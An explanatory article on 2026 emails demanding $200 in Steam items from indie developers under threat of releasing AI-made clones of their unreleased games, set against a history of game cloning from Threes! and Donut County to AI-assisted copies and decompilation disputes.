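# Extortion of game developers with threats of AI-made clones (2026)

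## How small games are sold and copied

From 30 September 2026, independent game developers reported emails demanding $200 in Steam items, virtual goods that users of the online store Steam can trade and that have a market price. The sender threatened to release an AI-made copy of the developer's unfinished game before the original came out unless the developer paid within 24 hours. Output Lag's *Valve won’t ban AI-made games* (2026) lists three games involved in such cases, and 稲川 (2026), in *「200ドル相当を払わなければクローンゲームを先に公開する」*, reported that a developer in Japan received the same demand. None of these reports includes proof that a sender had a copy ready, but journalists have documented AI-assisted copies of other games.

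Extortion, which some legal systems call blackmail, means demanding money or property with threats. Threatening to release an AI-made clone works only if the developer stands to lose something when the clone comes out first. How much the developer could lose depends on how small studios sell their games and on a trade in copies that is much older than the AI tools.

### From the first clip to release day

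Steam, run by the US company Valve, is the largest store for PC games. A small studio usually starts looking for players there long before it has anything to sell, and often first shows its game in a short clip on social media. In mid-March 2026 the developer Freya Holmér posted 50 seconds of a prototype in which the whole Tetris board rotates, and asked whether it was "anything". Hundreds of people replied, many begging for a playable version. In 404 Media's *AI Made Cloning Games Easier Than Ever*, Holmér said that a viewer can watch the clip and "understand the full extent of it", which made it a good advertisement but also gave strangers the whole idea.

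The studio next publishes a store page. Valve's developer guide, *Coming Soon*, recommends doing this as soon as the studio is ready to talk about the game in public, and requires it at least two weeks before release. The page includes images, a written description and ideally a gameplay trailer. The marketing blog How To Market A Game (2025) advises developers to settle the genre and art style first and to have enough art to show three different environments, though the art need not be final. A studio that follows this advice makes its main design decisions public while much of the game is still unbuilt.

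The store page exists largely to collect wishlists. A wishlist is a Steam user's list of games to hear about, and Steam emails the user when a game on it is released or discounted. Valve tells developers that this alone is reason to put the page up once they can show screenshots and describe the core of the game. Developers can also use the number of wishlists to estimate a game's popularity before release, Piotr Bajraszewski of 11 bit studios told GamesIndustry.biz. Valve's staff say that wishlists generally don't make Steam show a game to more people, except through the store's "Popular Upcoming" list. How To Market A Game estimates that a place on that list brings in roughly 750 to 2,000 new wishlists a day.

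Developers can also miss potential buyers by waiting to put up a Steam page. In 2017, video makers discovered a free demo by the developer Walt Destler, and by his estimate their videos drew more than seven million views. He had no Steam page to send those viewers to until February 2018. He told How To Market A Game that this was probably his "#1 regret".

A demo is a free playable part of a game, usually released before the full game to attract players. The busiest time for demos is Steam Next Fest, a recurring event in which unreleased games offer them to the public. Valve excludes games that are already on sale, so a studio cannot guard against copying by releasing its game before taking part. During the October 2026 event, *Game Developers Fear That Thieving AI Vibecoders Will Make Free Game Demos* (Grayson, 2026) described developers asking whether releasing any demo was worth the risk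 of a copy reaching the market before their game.

Studios earn almost nothing from the game during this period. Valve's *Pre-Purchasing on Steam* says advance orders tend to be ineffective except for heavily anticipated and marketed titles, and advises most studios to wait for release and offer a discount in the first week. Sales begin after Valve reviews and approves the finished game and the studio releases it. By then the design may have been public for months or years, and the studios that followed the standard marketing advice most closely will have shown the most of it.

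### Rules, looks and files

A clone is a game that closely imitates another's rules, look or name, whether or not it copies any code or art. *Better, worse or indistinguishable* (Warr, 2014) uses the word slightly more narrowly, for games that play like the original but have altered artwork and other assets. The broader definition is more useful here because it covers several different acts, which require different materials and leave different evidence.

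Copying a game's idea or rules means writing a new program that plays the same way. The software engineer Vittorio Romeo loved the phone game Super Hexagon, found that it had no PC version, and rebuilt its mechanics in a programming language he was learning. He didn't need any of the original's files. The law mostly lets anyone use a game's rules.

A former employee of Midnight Works, a Moldovan publisher, told 404 Media that the company would make a "stripped down clone" of a trending game and give it a similar name and style, hoping buyers would mistake it for the original. TCG Card Shop Simulator did well in 2024, and a game called Card Shop Game Store Simulator followed within months. Midnight Works did not respond to 404 Media's requests for comment.

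Copying code and art means taking the files themselves. Steelkrill Studio, the maker of the 2025 horror game The Backrooms 1998, learned of a stolen version when a commenter accused him of re-releasing his own game. He looked through the copy's files and found that almost everything matched, including childhood videos and family VHS tapes he had put into the original. He suspects decompilation, which turns a finished program back into something like its source code. The copy later disappeared from the console stores. The family videos are very clear evidence of copying, which a shared game idea such as a rotating Tetris board would not provide. They would strongly support a takedown notice, a rights holder's formal request that a store remove an infringing product.

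These acts correspond fairly well to the steps of a Steam campaign. A clip can be enough to copy the rule, and the store page shows the look and the name. An outsider has no program to take apart until there is a demo.

### Threes! and its imitators, 2014

Threes! is a phone game in which the player slides numbered tiles around a small grid and merges them into larger numbers. Asher Vollmer made the first prototype in ten hours. He and the artist Greg Wohlwend then spent at least half a year of the game's 14-month development trying variations, most of which they threw away. The game went on sale for iPhones on 6 February 2014 at $1.99 and reached the top of the paid charts.

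The Daily Dot's *2048 and the battle of the Threes clones* reports that a few weeks after Threes! launched, a Beijing company, Veewo Studio, released 1024 and told players in the store description that they did not need to pay for Threes! On 9 March a 19-year-old Italian programmer, Gabriele Cirulli, released 2048, a free browser game he had built over a weekend, based on the idea behind 1024 and another free game, also called 2048. Cirulli said he had not heard of Threes! when he made it. He ran no advertisements and published the source code for anyone to reuse. The site drew more than four million visitors in less than a week.

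The money went to the publisher Ketchapp, which within days released a mobile game with the same rules and name as Cirulli's game. According to GamesBeat's *Threes vs. 2048*, it became the top free iPhone app after 15 days. Cirulli told 404 Media that his only complaint about it is that its bugs let players cheat. The best-known clone of Threes! was therefore a copy of a copy of a copy, and at least one person in the chain did not know where it started.

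Threes! fell on the paid chart as 2048 rose, though it might well have fallen a month after launch anyway. According to PocketGamer.biz's *Fighting the monsters*, the imitators hurt the success of Threes! but didn't stop it from becoming a hit. The makers of Threes! responded by publishing about 45,000 words of their working correspondence. In the accompanying letter, quoted in Shacknews' *Threes studio reacts to clones by detailing 14-month development*, they contrasted their 14 months of work with "cloning or ripping off a design in a week". They also wrote that they had tried 2048's way of merging tiles and dropped it because it made the game too easy. Much of their effort had gone into finding out which rules to keep, and anyone could learn those rules by playing the finished $1.99 game for an afternoon.

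Even the makers of Threes were unsure what to call some of the copies. Pocket Gamer's *Threes risks being 'lost in the underbrush of copycats'* reported that Vollmer, in the letter, readily called a straight copy a clone but was more bothered by the near-copies. Warr played Threes and 2048 and found them similar but not identical. Some players thought 2048 was the better game, some thought it was a poor imitation, and others saw no difference except the price.

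### Hole.io and Donut County, 2018

Unlike Threes!, Ben Esposito's Donut County came out after a game that imitated it. Esposito, a Los Angeles developer, began work in 2012 on a game in which the player steers a hole in the ground that grows as it swallows things. He showed it at conventions for years and missed more than one release window. In June 2018, when he had little left to do but fix bugs, a friend sent him a screenshot of an Instagram advertisement for Hole.io, a free game in which the player steers a hole that grows as it swallows a city.

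Voodoo, a French company that had just received $200 million from Goldman Sachs, published Hole.io. The game was already number one on Apple's store when Esposito, the developer of Donut County, spoke to Kotaku. He called it a "cheap clone", and had found what he believed was the exact set of city artwork it used, on sale to any developer for $20. Pocket Gamer's *Donut County developer calls out clone of his unreleased game on Twitter* (2018) noted real differences, since Donut County tells a story while Hole.io has players compete, but found it hard to believe that Voodoo had come up with the central mechanic itself. Voodoo argued that developers everywhere build on one another's work and that the two games gave players different experiences.

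The accusation was that the game's rule had been copied, and nobody alleged stolen code. It is also unclear who was responsible for any copying. In Engadget's *Mobile-gaming titans keep ripping off indies* (2018), a Voodoo executive says that outside developers send in early builds or videos and the company picks which to publish. Esposito accepted that Voodoo might not have known his game existed.

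Donut County came out on 28 August, two months after Hole.io. By the end of the year Hole.io had more than 10 million downloads on Google Play, Destructoid reported, and ranked fifth among the year's free iPhone games. Apple (2018) named Donut County its iPhone Game of the Year, an award Threes! had won in 2014.

### What being first is worth

The first developer to release a game based on a new idea gets the attention for it, and an original released after its clone can look like the imitation. Esposito joked that players might take his game for a sequel to Hole.io and said he would settle for that.

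Vlambeer, the two-person Dutch studio behind Ridiculous Fishing, had released an early browser version of the game and was still working on the phone version when another company released Ninja Fishing, which used the same idea. "It almost killed the company right there and then," Vlambeer's Rami Ismail told Kotaku. Much of the damage he described was to morale. For months, he said, he and his colleagues sat at their computers "without any spark or enthusiasm". Ridiculous Fishing reached phones in 2013, about two years after the clone, and won an Apple Design Award.

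So a game can survive being released after a similar one, but being released first does not guarantee it the larger audience. Threes! came out first, yet a copy, 2048, reached more people. Price complicates the comparison, because 2048 and Hole.io were free while Threes! and Donut County were not, and a free game will usually get more downloads whichever comes out first. Awards also don't measure the sales an original lost. Fortnite's best-known mode was based on the earlier PUBG: Battlegrounds, and Fortnite has been among the world's most-played games for years. Romeo's free Open Hexagon reached PCs before Super Hexagon, whose creator, Terry Cavanagh, was a little upset but "basically alright" with it.

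The originals that survived being cloned had more than the rule that was copied. Donut County had a story, a publisher and years of showings to convention audiences. A studio with one unreleased game and a few thousand wishlists has fewer advantages, but it keeps those wishlists if a clone comes out first. On release day, Steam still emails the people who wishlisted the original, while the clone has to find its own buyers.

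### What copying used to cost

In 2014, Warr wrote, making a basic clone took a programmer able to rebuild the original's mechanics and a new set of images and sounds. The images and sounds could be cheap, if Esposito was right about the $20 artwork, but a capable programmer was harder to find. Cirulli finished 2048 in a weekend, but he could already program, and he has said he struggled with the algorithm and nearly gave up. 2048 is also a very small game, with one screen and four possible moves. For independent games more generally, Grayson says the work used to take at least a few weeks or months.

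At that price, threatening to clone someone's unfinished game for $200 would have made little financial sense. Anyone skilled enough to carry out the threat could have earned more in an ordinary job, and the victim could work that out as easily as the sender. Generative AI, software that produces text, code, images or sound from instructions or examples, reduces the skill and time that cloning takes. The copier no longer has to be a programmer and can use vibe coding, which means making software by telling an AI what one wants, without writing or closely reading the code. Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct software over many steps with little human help, can also do most of the work.

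## January to September 2026: AI cuts copying from months to days

Between January and September 2026, people copied at least four unfinished games in full view of the developers, and each time somebody blamed AI. The evidence that AI was used ranges from a confession on YouTube to misshapen pawprints. One copier had a first version to show in under five hours, while another took more than five weeks and apparently didn't use AI.

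### Haunted Paws and Ghostly Whiskers, January

Lazy Flock, a two-person studio, had spent several years promoting Haunted Paws, a mild horror game in which two players control puppies looking for their missing human in a haunted mansion. The game still had no firm release date when the studio found a PlayStation Store page for Ghostly Whiskers, in which two players control cats looking for their missing human in a haunted mansion. On 7 January, Lazy Flock posted a picture of the page and wrote that the game "steals our concept, visuals, and story, using AI-generated assets". GamesRadar+'s *Indie devs behind adorable co-op horror game* named Nostra Games as the developer of Ghostly Whiskers.

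The evidence of AI use is in the artwork. The picture at the top of the store page showed over-sharp animals and misshapen pawprints, and GamesRadar+ thought it looked AI-generated. On Steam, Nostra had already disclosed that another of its games might contain AI-generated textures. Valve requires that disclosure but the PlayStation Store doesn't, so the page for Ghostly Whiskers had none. This evidence doesn't show whether AI wrote the game's code, and Lazy Flock did not claim that it had.

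It is hard to tell how much Nostra copied, because its store page had no screenshots or footage. Push Square, in *Haunted Paws Dev Accuses New Cosy PS5, PS4 Horror* (2026), could find no gameplay video elsewhere, and Haunted Paws itself was unreleased, so there was little to compare. It is also not known when Nostra started work. Lazy Flock had been showing its game for years, so a studio would have had time to make the lookalike without AI. The case is good evidence that a lookalike can reach a big store before the original does, but almost no evidence of how quickly a game can be copied.

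Ghostly Whiskers went on sale despite the accusation. Its PlayStation Store page has 43 player ratings, averaging 3.4 out of five stars, which suggests a small audience. It was one of many such releases from Nostra. Players could easily confuse Nostra's Hole Digging Master with A Game About Digging A Hole, and its Ultra Bonk Survivors closely resembles Megabonk, a 2025 hit. Those two games were already popular when Nostra's versions appeared, whereas Haunted Paws had not yet sold a copy.

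### Typing Room, March

The Japanese developer and YouTuber Kamaboko was making a game in which the player fends off attackers by typing. Kotaku calls it Typing Room, while Automaton's *AI-generated rip-off of unfinished Japanese indie game beats original to release* calls it Typing Magician. Kamaboko posted the first development video on 26 February. The videos showed gameplay and described finished and planned features. On 4 March, someone using the name Kamaboko Kōsatsu Kōsatsu uploaded a game with the same title to Unityroom, a Japanese site where anyone can publish small browser games for free and earn a little from advertising.

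The copier then posted a video admitting to the copying. They had given Kamaboko's videos to a generative AI model and asked it for a game with the same specifications. According to Kotaku, they had also used the user manual that Kamaboko had published. That would have helped a good deal, since a manual explains what a copier would otherwise have to work out from footage. The copier called the result a complete rip-off and added that ideas have no copyright.

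How long the copying took is less certain. Automaton reports about two hours and Kotaku two days. Both figures come from the copier, who had good reason to give a low number, having called Kamaboko lazy and compared the skill needed to that of a part-time job in a convenience store. The dates set a firmer limit of six days, the time between Kamaboko's first video and the upload.

The copy drew almost 30,000 hits and reached Unityroom's list of popular new releases. It was still online when Kotaku covered the affair. The copier described the game as revenge for an earlier fan game in which Kamaboko had used material from Pokémon and Palworld, so money doesn't seem to have been the motive. More people might copy a game out of spite if it takes a weekend rather than months of programming.

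Some Japanese developers wrote on X that the case had made them worry about posting videos of unfinished work. The blogger whose post had made the affair widely known advised developers to claim a store page early and hold back detailed specifications until the game was well advanced. Small studios would find it hard to hold back details, because they get wishlists by showing their games early.

### The rotating Tetris board, March

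Holmér posted her 50-second clip on 17 March. When a piece lands in her prototype, the screen turns 90 degrees toward the side where it landed. The clip had more than two million views on X by the next day. One user replied that somebody could turn it into a game "by tomorrow". PC Gamer's *After this game dev shared her prototype online* (2026) reported that the same user posted a video of a rotating Tetris four hours and 39 minutes after Holmér's post, and credited AI with making it.

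This is the most reliable timing for any of the 2026 clones, because it comes from two public posts rather than anyone's memory or boasting. However, it measures the time taken to produce a video of a game, not a finished product. Charlie Greenman told 404 Media that his version, Rotris, took several prompts and about a day. Another, Blockfall, appeared within days of the clip, and its developer did not reply to questions. Holmér saw up to four copies, at least one of them in mobile app stores.

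The copiers were working from an unfinished design. Holmér had not yet decided how a player would win or lose, and months later she was still thinking about the scoring and how blocks should clear. Anyone making a playable version had to settle those questions or leave them out, and most of the answers came from Tetris. Holmér said viewers understood her clip quickly because they already knew Tetris. A copier using an AI model benefits in much the same way and only needs to explain the rotation. The copies lacked the finesse of her animations, which a one-sentence description would not convey.

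None of the copies is known to have found much of an audience. Greenman said of his that "no one was interested". The harm to Holmér was mostly stress. She told PC Gamer that she would normally have taken time to explore the idea but felt pressed to release her version as soon as possible, and she hurried to put together a Steam page. By the time she spoke to 404 Media, both players and copiers had lost interest in the clip, and she felt free to work slowly again.

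Lucas Pope, who made *Papers, Please*, said on a podcast in April that he didn't feel comfortable sharing much about his current work in case somebody used AI to copy it. In *Fighting in the Clone Wars With Sloppy Forgeries*, Klepek (2026) described how viral clips, one of the few promising ways left for a small game to get noticed, had become a risk. By then, some studios had begun to hide their work or cancel demos.

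Bad copies can also help a developer, but only if disappointed players can find the original. Glass Gecko Games first showed its fishing game Scale the Depths as a game jam project, a small game made quickly for an event, and released it on Steam on 28 May. It went viral, and many mobile imitations followed. The developers told Automaton, in *The developers of a viral fishing game faced countless AI slop, mobile clones*, that the knockoffs were so poor they ended up advertising the real game.

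### What a model could build in July

The programming author Al Sweigart described failures as well as successes, whereas people who boast about a clone show the version that worked. In *Vibe Coded Games Experiments*, Sweigart (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the US company Anthropic, for generic games in various programming languages and on several platforms. He reported on 16 July that some worked decently, others were rough and others failed altogether.

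The successes, written in Python, include Tetris, Snake, Solitaire, Space Invaders, Asteroids, Connect Four, 2048 and Super Hexagon. Gabriele Cirulli and Vittorio Romeo had once rebuilt the last two, respectively, by hand. In July 2026 a person without either man's training could get a working version of either game by asking an AI for it.

Sweigart gave no scores or times and judged the games himself, so his experiment can't provide a success rate. He also didn't ask the model to copy anything new. A model asked for 2048 has probably learned from some of the many versions with public code, including Cirulli's own, but for an unreleased game it has only what the copier can show or describe. The results are therefore a fair guide to copying old games and new ones that add a twist to an old one, as Holmér's did, but a poor guide to copying more unusual games.

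None of the games came close to commercial quality, and Sweigart would not have paid 99 cents for them. He linked this to a lack of what designers call "juice", the small movements, sounds and effects that make a game pleasant to play. The games made by Holmér's copiers had also lacked it.

His results were out of date within three months. By October people were using a newer Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, for programming work that had previously taken specialists months. On 30 October 渡邉 (2026), in *ゲーム制作にかかる時間は30分で模倣作も次々登場､生成AIが変える開発現場と｢アイデアを先に出したら負ける｣時代*, put the time to make a game at 30 minutes and described an era in which the developer who reveals an idea first loses. Making a game that players would mistake for somebody else's takes longer.

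AI did not save much time on every clone. Cutting Cirulli's weekend of work to an afternoon would not have changed much for Threes!, but the saving is much bigger for the somewhat larger games covered by Grayson's older estimate of weeks or months. The largest change is for people who could not program, who would have needed years of learning first. Jeremy Morris, a media professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, told 404 Media that AI had not created a new problem and "just amplifies the amount that people can do". That seems right for the number of clones, but AI also brings in new people. The Unityroom copier, who wanted revenge and not a business, might never have bothered before.

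### Needle in a Haystack Simulator, from August

On 22 August a developer known as Nas, who releases games as Studio Bitdot, posted a clip of a game about finding one needle in five million pieces of hay. Players can sell treasures they find along the way and buy tools that speed up the search. The clip had passed 50 million views by mid-September, according to *Viral Needle In A Haystack Simulator Spawns Countless Clones* (Zollner, 2026). Nas put up a Steam page within a week and planned to release the game in the last quarter of the year.

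The fastest copies appeared on Roblox, a platform where users build games for one another. Gizmodo's *Man Teases Most Infuriating Game Ever, Roblox Vultures Immediately Steal His Idea* (2026) reported that another developer, twoket9, counted 14 within 48 hours. twoket9 did not say that AI had built them, and people who knew Roblox were not surprised. The number may reflect the habits of Roblox developers more than the use of AI. Gizmodo's writer, who programs about once a decade, thought he could make something similar with ordinary game-making software, though perhaps not overnight.

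Copies then spread to Steam, where journalists counted them differently. On 14 September GamesRadar+'s *The Steam ripoff market is so bad* found eight games with a similar title and concept, several called Needle In A Haystack with slightly different capitalization. Three days later Zollner also counted at least eight with similar names, and a few with other titles, such as Hay! One Billion!, brought the total to more than ten. On 18 October Parker (2026), in *Devs Of Needle In A Haystack Clone Angry It's Been Cloned*, counted at least 14. These figures are compatible because the eight are games with nearly the same name in mid-September, while the 14 are all the games Parker considered clones a month later. It is a coincidence that twoket9 also found 14 on Roblox.

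Some of the haystack pages on Steam were for games that had not yet come out, so the count measures how many people hoped to attract players searching for the viral game. Far fewer had something playable. zukalous (2026), in *AI Cloners Are Here. Are Indie Devs Cooked?*, mentions one clone that released a demo and another that released a full version before Nas could.

Zollner suspected AI because the clones had appeared so quickly and a few of the logos looked like ChatGPT's work. Most of the pages carried no AI disclosure, but a developer passing off a copy has little reason to disclose how it was made. The logos are also weak evidence, because someone can generate a logo with AI and still program the game by hand, or never make the game at all.

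The clone with the clearest dates seems to have been made without AI. A studio called NoGlyph released its Needle In A Haystack on 29 September, 38 days after Nas's clip and before Nas's planned release window for the original. It had demo builds ready by 20 September. Parker wrote that the game didn't appear to be vibe-coded at all, and its Steam page had no AI disclosure. If he is right, NoGlyph would have released its game before Nas even without coding agents. The idea was simple enough for a capable team to build the game in about five weeks, and tens of millions of views made it worthwhile.

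Nas could do little except label the real game. The developer added a red box to its picture on Steam to mark it as the original and described it as "the one and only". GamesRadar+'s *The Robloxification of Steam* reported that Nas also apologized for the flood of imitations. Other games were copied that summer too. Zollner describes countless copies of the surprise hit Meccha Chameleon, some differing only in the player's character, and a run of AI-assisted tidying games that followed Librarian: Tidy Up the Arcane Library!

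On October 16 one copier, Little Field Studios, released A Game About Needle In A Haystack. The next day another copier, NoGlyph, accused it of stealing code. NoGlyph said the game's files contained 13 of its own classes, which are named units of a program. In that part of the program, more than half of the functions matched exactly. NoGlyph's lead developer, Jahvin, counted 39 routines that were identical byte for byte. Some of NoGlyph's error messages also appeared word for word. One was about a shader, a small program that controls how things look on screen, and Little Field's game did not contain that shader. In Japan, *"後追い"が"クローン"におかんむり…！？干し草ゲームの模倣作品、別の模倣作にコード盗用主張* (焦生肉, 2026) reported the dispute and also noted the matching file names.

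NoGlyph said the copied code matched its demo builds of 20 and 21 September, according to GamesRadar+'s *Dev who copied a popular game on Steam complains*. The accused game disappeared from Steam around 20 October. Valve appears to have removed it, but nobody has confirmed the reason. Steam users showed NoGlyph little sympathy, and some called the copying karma.

The details come from NoGlyph, which had an interest in getting rid of a rival. If they are accurate, they are strong evidence of copying. Two teams writing similar games, or two people asking the same AI model for the same game, might end up with some of the same names, but they would be very unlikely to end up with the same error message about a shader that only one of them had. The evidence that AI was used is weaker. NoGlyph's post did not say that Little Field had used it. Parker considered the matches a typical sign of decompilation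 with the help of Claude, but any copying from files would leave identical code, with or without AI.

### Copying from a clip and copying from a file

Someone who copies from a clip can see what a game does but has to guess the rest. In the haystack game, the program contains the price of a better tool, the chance of finding treasure, and the method that lets an ordinary computer handle five million pieces of hay. The copier must invent all of these, and AI can help by filling the gaps with whatever similar games usually do. The result is a new program with the original's idea and perhaps its look, but its details will differ and often be worse. The original developer then has little evidence of copying except the resemblance and the dates.

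The game's files contain those numbers, along with the pictures, sounds and program. Decompiled code lacks the original programmers' notes and often many of their names for things, so a specialist used to need a lot of patience to understand it. AI models are good at reading such code. Parker wrote in *Microsoft And Epic Games Suddenly Agree That AI Is Theft* (2026) that by late October, decompilations that had once taken months or even years were appearing daily, and he credited Claude Opus 5.5 for much of the change. That month the developers of Slay the Spire 2, RimWorld and Celeste sent takedown notices to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, over published versions of their games' code.

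Those games were popular and already on sale, and the people who took them apart were giving the code away. Little Field's game is closer to what a small studio fears, because NoGlyph traced the code to a demo. Little Field released it less than four weeks after NoGlyph's demo builds, which is slower than the headlines about decompilation would suggest and far longer than the few hours between Holmér's clip and its first copy. Deviant Legal's *How to legally protect your video game from AI clones* (2026), a law firm's guide for game developers, says that AI can help someone turn a clip or a demo into a working imitation in days or even hours. The clip cases support this. For demos, the haystack dispute gives only an upper limit, since nobody outside Little Field knows when its work began.

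Copying games from their files predates AI. The maker of The Backrooms 1998 did not suggest that AI had run the decompiler he blamed. The family videos in the stolen version of his game and NoGlyph's stray error message are both leftovers from the original files. Someone copying from files has to find and remove such leftovers, a problem that doesn't arise when copying from a clip.

A publisher called Cool Devs published the stolen version of The Backrooms 1998, but the game's developer believes that Midnight Works was behind the theft. Luke Wild, a YouTuber, has spent years documenting small studios that he says all stem from Midnight Works and upload the same games under slightly different titles. After the stolen version left the console stores, other Cool Devs games returned there, some under new publisher names. Midnight Works' involvement remains an allegation.

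A former Midnight Works employee, who asked for anonymity, told 404 Media that the company took a few months to make each stripped-down clone, rebuilding the original's rules by hand and sometimes copying assets from its files. The employee said that staff used generative AI "at every step", for banners, screenshots, menus and 3D models, and that the company then filled the store page with keywords so that people searching for the original would find the copy.

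If the account is accurate, a company that said it had 300 employees needed months to make a clone even with AI, while Greenman needed a day. The difference is probably mostly due to the complexity of the games. A shop simulator sold on a console has 3D rooms and dozens of items and must pass the store's technical checks, while Rotris has only a grid and some blocks. The former employee may also have been describing a time when AI could draw a banner but wasn't yet reliable enough to write the whole program.

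### Which games are easy to copy

zukalous offers a rule. A clone can hurt a game only if the art style is not distinctive, the idea has already gone extremely viral and other games have already explored the genre. All three must apply, and zukalous advises developers to go on showing their games early. zukalous sells marketing courses to developers and so has an interest in their continuing to market. Even so, the rule fits the haystack game very well. Hay needs no special art, the clip had tens of millions of views, and plenty of earlier games let players buy upgrades to speed up a slow task.

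The rule fits the cases from early 2026 less well. Typing Room had a YouTuber's audience, and its copier acted on a grudge. Haunted Paws had years of artwork behind it and was far less famous than the haystack clip. The rule may still hold for lost sales, since there is no sign that either clone took many players from the original, but it doesn't predict whom copiers will pick. Now that a copy takes a day or two of someone's time, a small grievance or a modest hope of profit can be reason enough to make one.

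The easiest games to copy from a clip are those a viewer could explain in a sentence, especially one that mentions a famous game. A game with one rule and one screen is much easier to reproduce than one with a long series of levels, because there is less to make and test. A story, hand-drawn characters or an economy that stays balanced for 20 hours doesn't appear in 50 seconds of footage, so the AI has to invent its own. Copying Donut County's hole mechanic from a clip would have taken an afternoon in 2026, but its story would still have been hard to copy.

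Whether AI can copy how a game feels to play is more disputed. The chief executive of the company that publishes Probably Stolen told developers not to worry about AI clones because game feel is "impossible to copy", as GamesRadar+ reported in *Probably Stolen publisher CEO tells game devs not to stress*. Rotris and Sweigart's arcade games support a weaker claim, that people who built small games with AI in the first half of 2026 usually got the feel wrong. The models are improving too quickly to call it impossible. The chief executive's argument also doesn't apply to copies made from a game's files. The stolen version of The Backrooms 1998 would have felt like the original because it consisted almost entirely of the original's files.

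A long story or careful animation doesn't give much protection against that kind of copying, because both are in the files. The main exception is anything that runs on the developer's own servers, such as the system that matches players in an online game. A copier who takes apart the files on a player's computer still has to build whatever runs on the servers. Small single-player games seldom rely on servers, and a demo of one contains everything the demo needs to run.

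## The emails demanding $200, from 30 September 2026

On 30 September, the day after NoGlyph released its haystack game, a developer called Weasel Pit reported an email from someone who demanded payment for not publishing a clone. Two more developers reported very similar emails over the next three weeks. No copier in the haystack, Tetris or typing-game cases is reported to have asked the original developer for money. They published their copies and hoped for buyers, attention or revenge.

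### What the sender demanded

The fullest account of the wording comes from the last of the three emails, which Takashi Mochibe, a Japanese developer of tactical role-playing games, made public on 18 October. According to 稲川, the sender claimed to have used AI tools to rebuild a similar game and to be ready to release it on Steam before Mochibe released his. The sender gave Mochibe one chance to prevent this by handing over $200 in Steam items within 24 hours. The sender also promised an attached video as proof that the game existed, and ruled out any negotiation.

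Weasel Pit's email had the same price, form of payment and deadline as Mochibe's, and Output Lag calls the two demands nearly identical. The promised video and the refusal to negotiate appear only in accounts of Mochibe's email.

The $200 demand was about 30,000 yen, the figure a Japanese headline used. A worried developer might pay that little without asking anyone, since an hour or two of a lawyer's time could cost as much. The sender asked the same amount for quite different games. Mochibe's game belongs to a series with more than 35,000 downloads, and a sender who had looked into that might have asked him for more. The flat price suggests that the sender emailed a standard text to many developers, as Mochibe also concluded.

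Steam items suit this kind of demand because a developer can hand them over without a bank transfer, and one who sells on Steam will probably know how they work. Valve would still be able to see the trade, since it would pass between two accounts on its service.

A developer who paid would get only a promise. The sender did not offer to hand over the copy, and the developer could not know whether the sender had deleted it or would demand another $200 later. The 24-hour limit left little time to consider this or to find out whether other studios had received the same message.

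### Iron Pilgrim, 30 September

Weasel Pit is making Iron Pilgrim, a roguelite, a game where a player who dies starts again on reshuffled levels but keeps some of the rewards. The developer wrote on Reddit that "someone recreated my game with AI" and was threatening to publish it on Steam, and posted the email on X. 松本 (2026), in *AIクローンゲームを先に出すぞと“身代金”要求*, reported that Weasel Pit did not intend to pay and thought the sender had worked from footage on social media.

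That theory is a reasonable explanation of how somebody could have copied Iron Pilgrim, since Freya Holmér's first copier needed only a 50-second clip and less than five hours. It isn't evidence that anybody did. Weasel Pit seems to have taken the sender's word that a copy existed. Neither 松本 nor Output Lag mentions the developer seeing the copy or a video of it.

Journalists differed in how far they believed the sender. The headline of GRYOnline.pl's *Autor klona zażądał 200 dolarów za niewydawanie podróbki na Steamie* called the sender the author of the clone, as though the clone certainly existed, although the summary below it attributed the claim of copying to the developer. The headline of *「クローンゲームを先に発売されたくなければ3万円払え」との“ゲーム開発者脅迫メール”が相次ぐ* (Furukawa, 2026), published on 2 October, was more careful and called the threat nasty but probably a bluff. Furukawa wrote that more than one developer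 had by then reported such an email.

### Was the first report a stunt?

The site InTheIndie suggested that Weasel Pit had staged the threat to advertise Iron Pilgrim. It had found an earlier Reddit thread in which another developer was showing a game about 35,000 clovers, only one of which has four leaves. Weasel Pit had told that developer that if the game came out on Steam, Weasel Pit would make and release a free version.

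The remark is awkward for Weasel Pit, who had threatened another developer with roughly what the email's sender was now threatening to do to Iron Pilgrim, though without asking for money. It is a fair reason to have less sympathy, but a much weaker reason to think the email was fake, because being unpleasant to a stranger on Reddit is very different from forging an extortion attempt.

There are better grounds for suspicion than the remark. Anyone can fake a picture of an email in a few minutes. Iron Pilgrim, like any unreleased game, also needed wishlists, and a story about AI and extortion was likely to spread among developers who were already worried about clones. But these points would apply to any small studio that published such an email, so they are a reason to want more evidence rather than a case against Weasel Pit in particular.

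松本 reported that Weasel Pit admitted the clover remark had been wrong and apologized to the other developer, but denied staging the email. Weasel Pit argued that other developers were getting the same message.

### Circusar, 2 October

One of them was Psicodart Games, which is making an action roguelike called Circusar. It reported a similar demand from a sender using the same name as Weasel Pit's sender. Output Lag dates this demand to 2 October. The sender's name may be false, or may belong to someone who had nothing to do with the emails.

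Psicodart's report makes it harder to believe that the threat was a stunt. If Weasel Pit invented the threat, then either Psicodart was in on it, Psicodart made up its own email after reading about the first, somebody else who had read about the first sent Psicodart a real one, or Weasel Pit sent the second email itself. All of these are possible, but each requires more people to have behaved badly, or one person to have behaved much worse, than if somebody was simply emailing developers of unreleased games.

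The matching name is limited evidence because Weasel Pit had already made it public, so anybody inventing or imitating an email on 2 October could have copied it. An email that reached Psicodart before 30 September would have been far better evidence. The routing records that mail servers add to each message might show whether the two emails came from the same place, but nobody has reported comparing them.

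The second report makes it likely that there was at least one real sender, though there is still a small chance that the first email was staged and later ones were imitations. It provides no evidence about whether anyone had copied either game. Neither 松本 nor Output Lag mentions an attached video in Psicodart's case, or any reply to the sender.

### Dragon's Chronicles, 18 October

Mochibe's game, Dragon's Chronicles: Twin Stars of Reginleiv, is the latest in his studio's tactical series and is due on Steam in the first quarter of 2027. Both sides move at the same time, and players have a lot of freedom in how they fight. Copying it would take more work than copying a Tetris game with a rotating board.

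He looked for the video that was supposed to prove the copy existed, but the sender hadn't attached one. This is the only one of the three cases in which reporters say whether there was proof. The video was also the only part of the email that a recipient could check immediately. The sender may have forgotten to attach it, but someone who had a video could have sent it once Mochibe wrote back.

According to 稲川, Mochibe replied that if the sender had really copied his game and made a better tactical RPG, he would buy it for $200. Output Lag describes a different, public reply, in which Mochibe asked whether $200 wasn't "pretty cheap" and told the sender to go ahead and copy the game, but to expect to regret it. Both accounts could be true, since he could have sent one reply and posted the other.

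Mochibe thought the email was probably spam sent to developers more or less at random, but he advised other developers to be careful. He was sure that nobody could easily copy his game with AI. He has some experience with the technology, since the game's Steam page discloses AI-generated material in some of its illustrations, icons and character voices.

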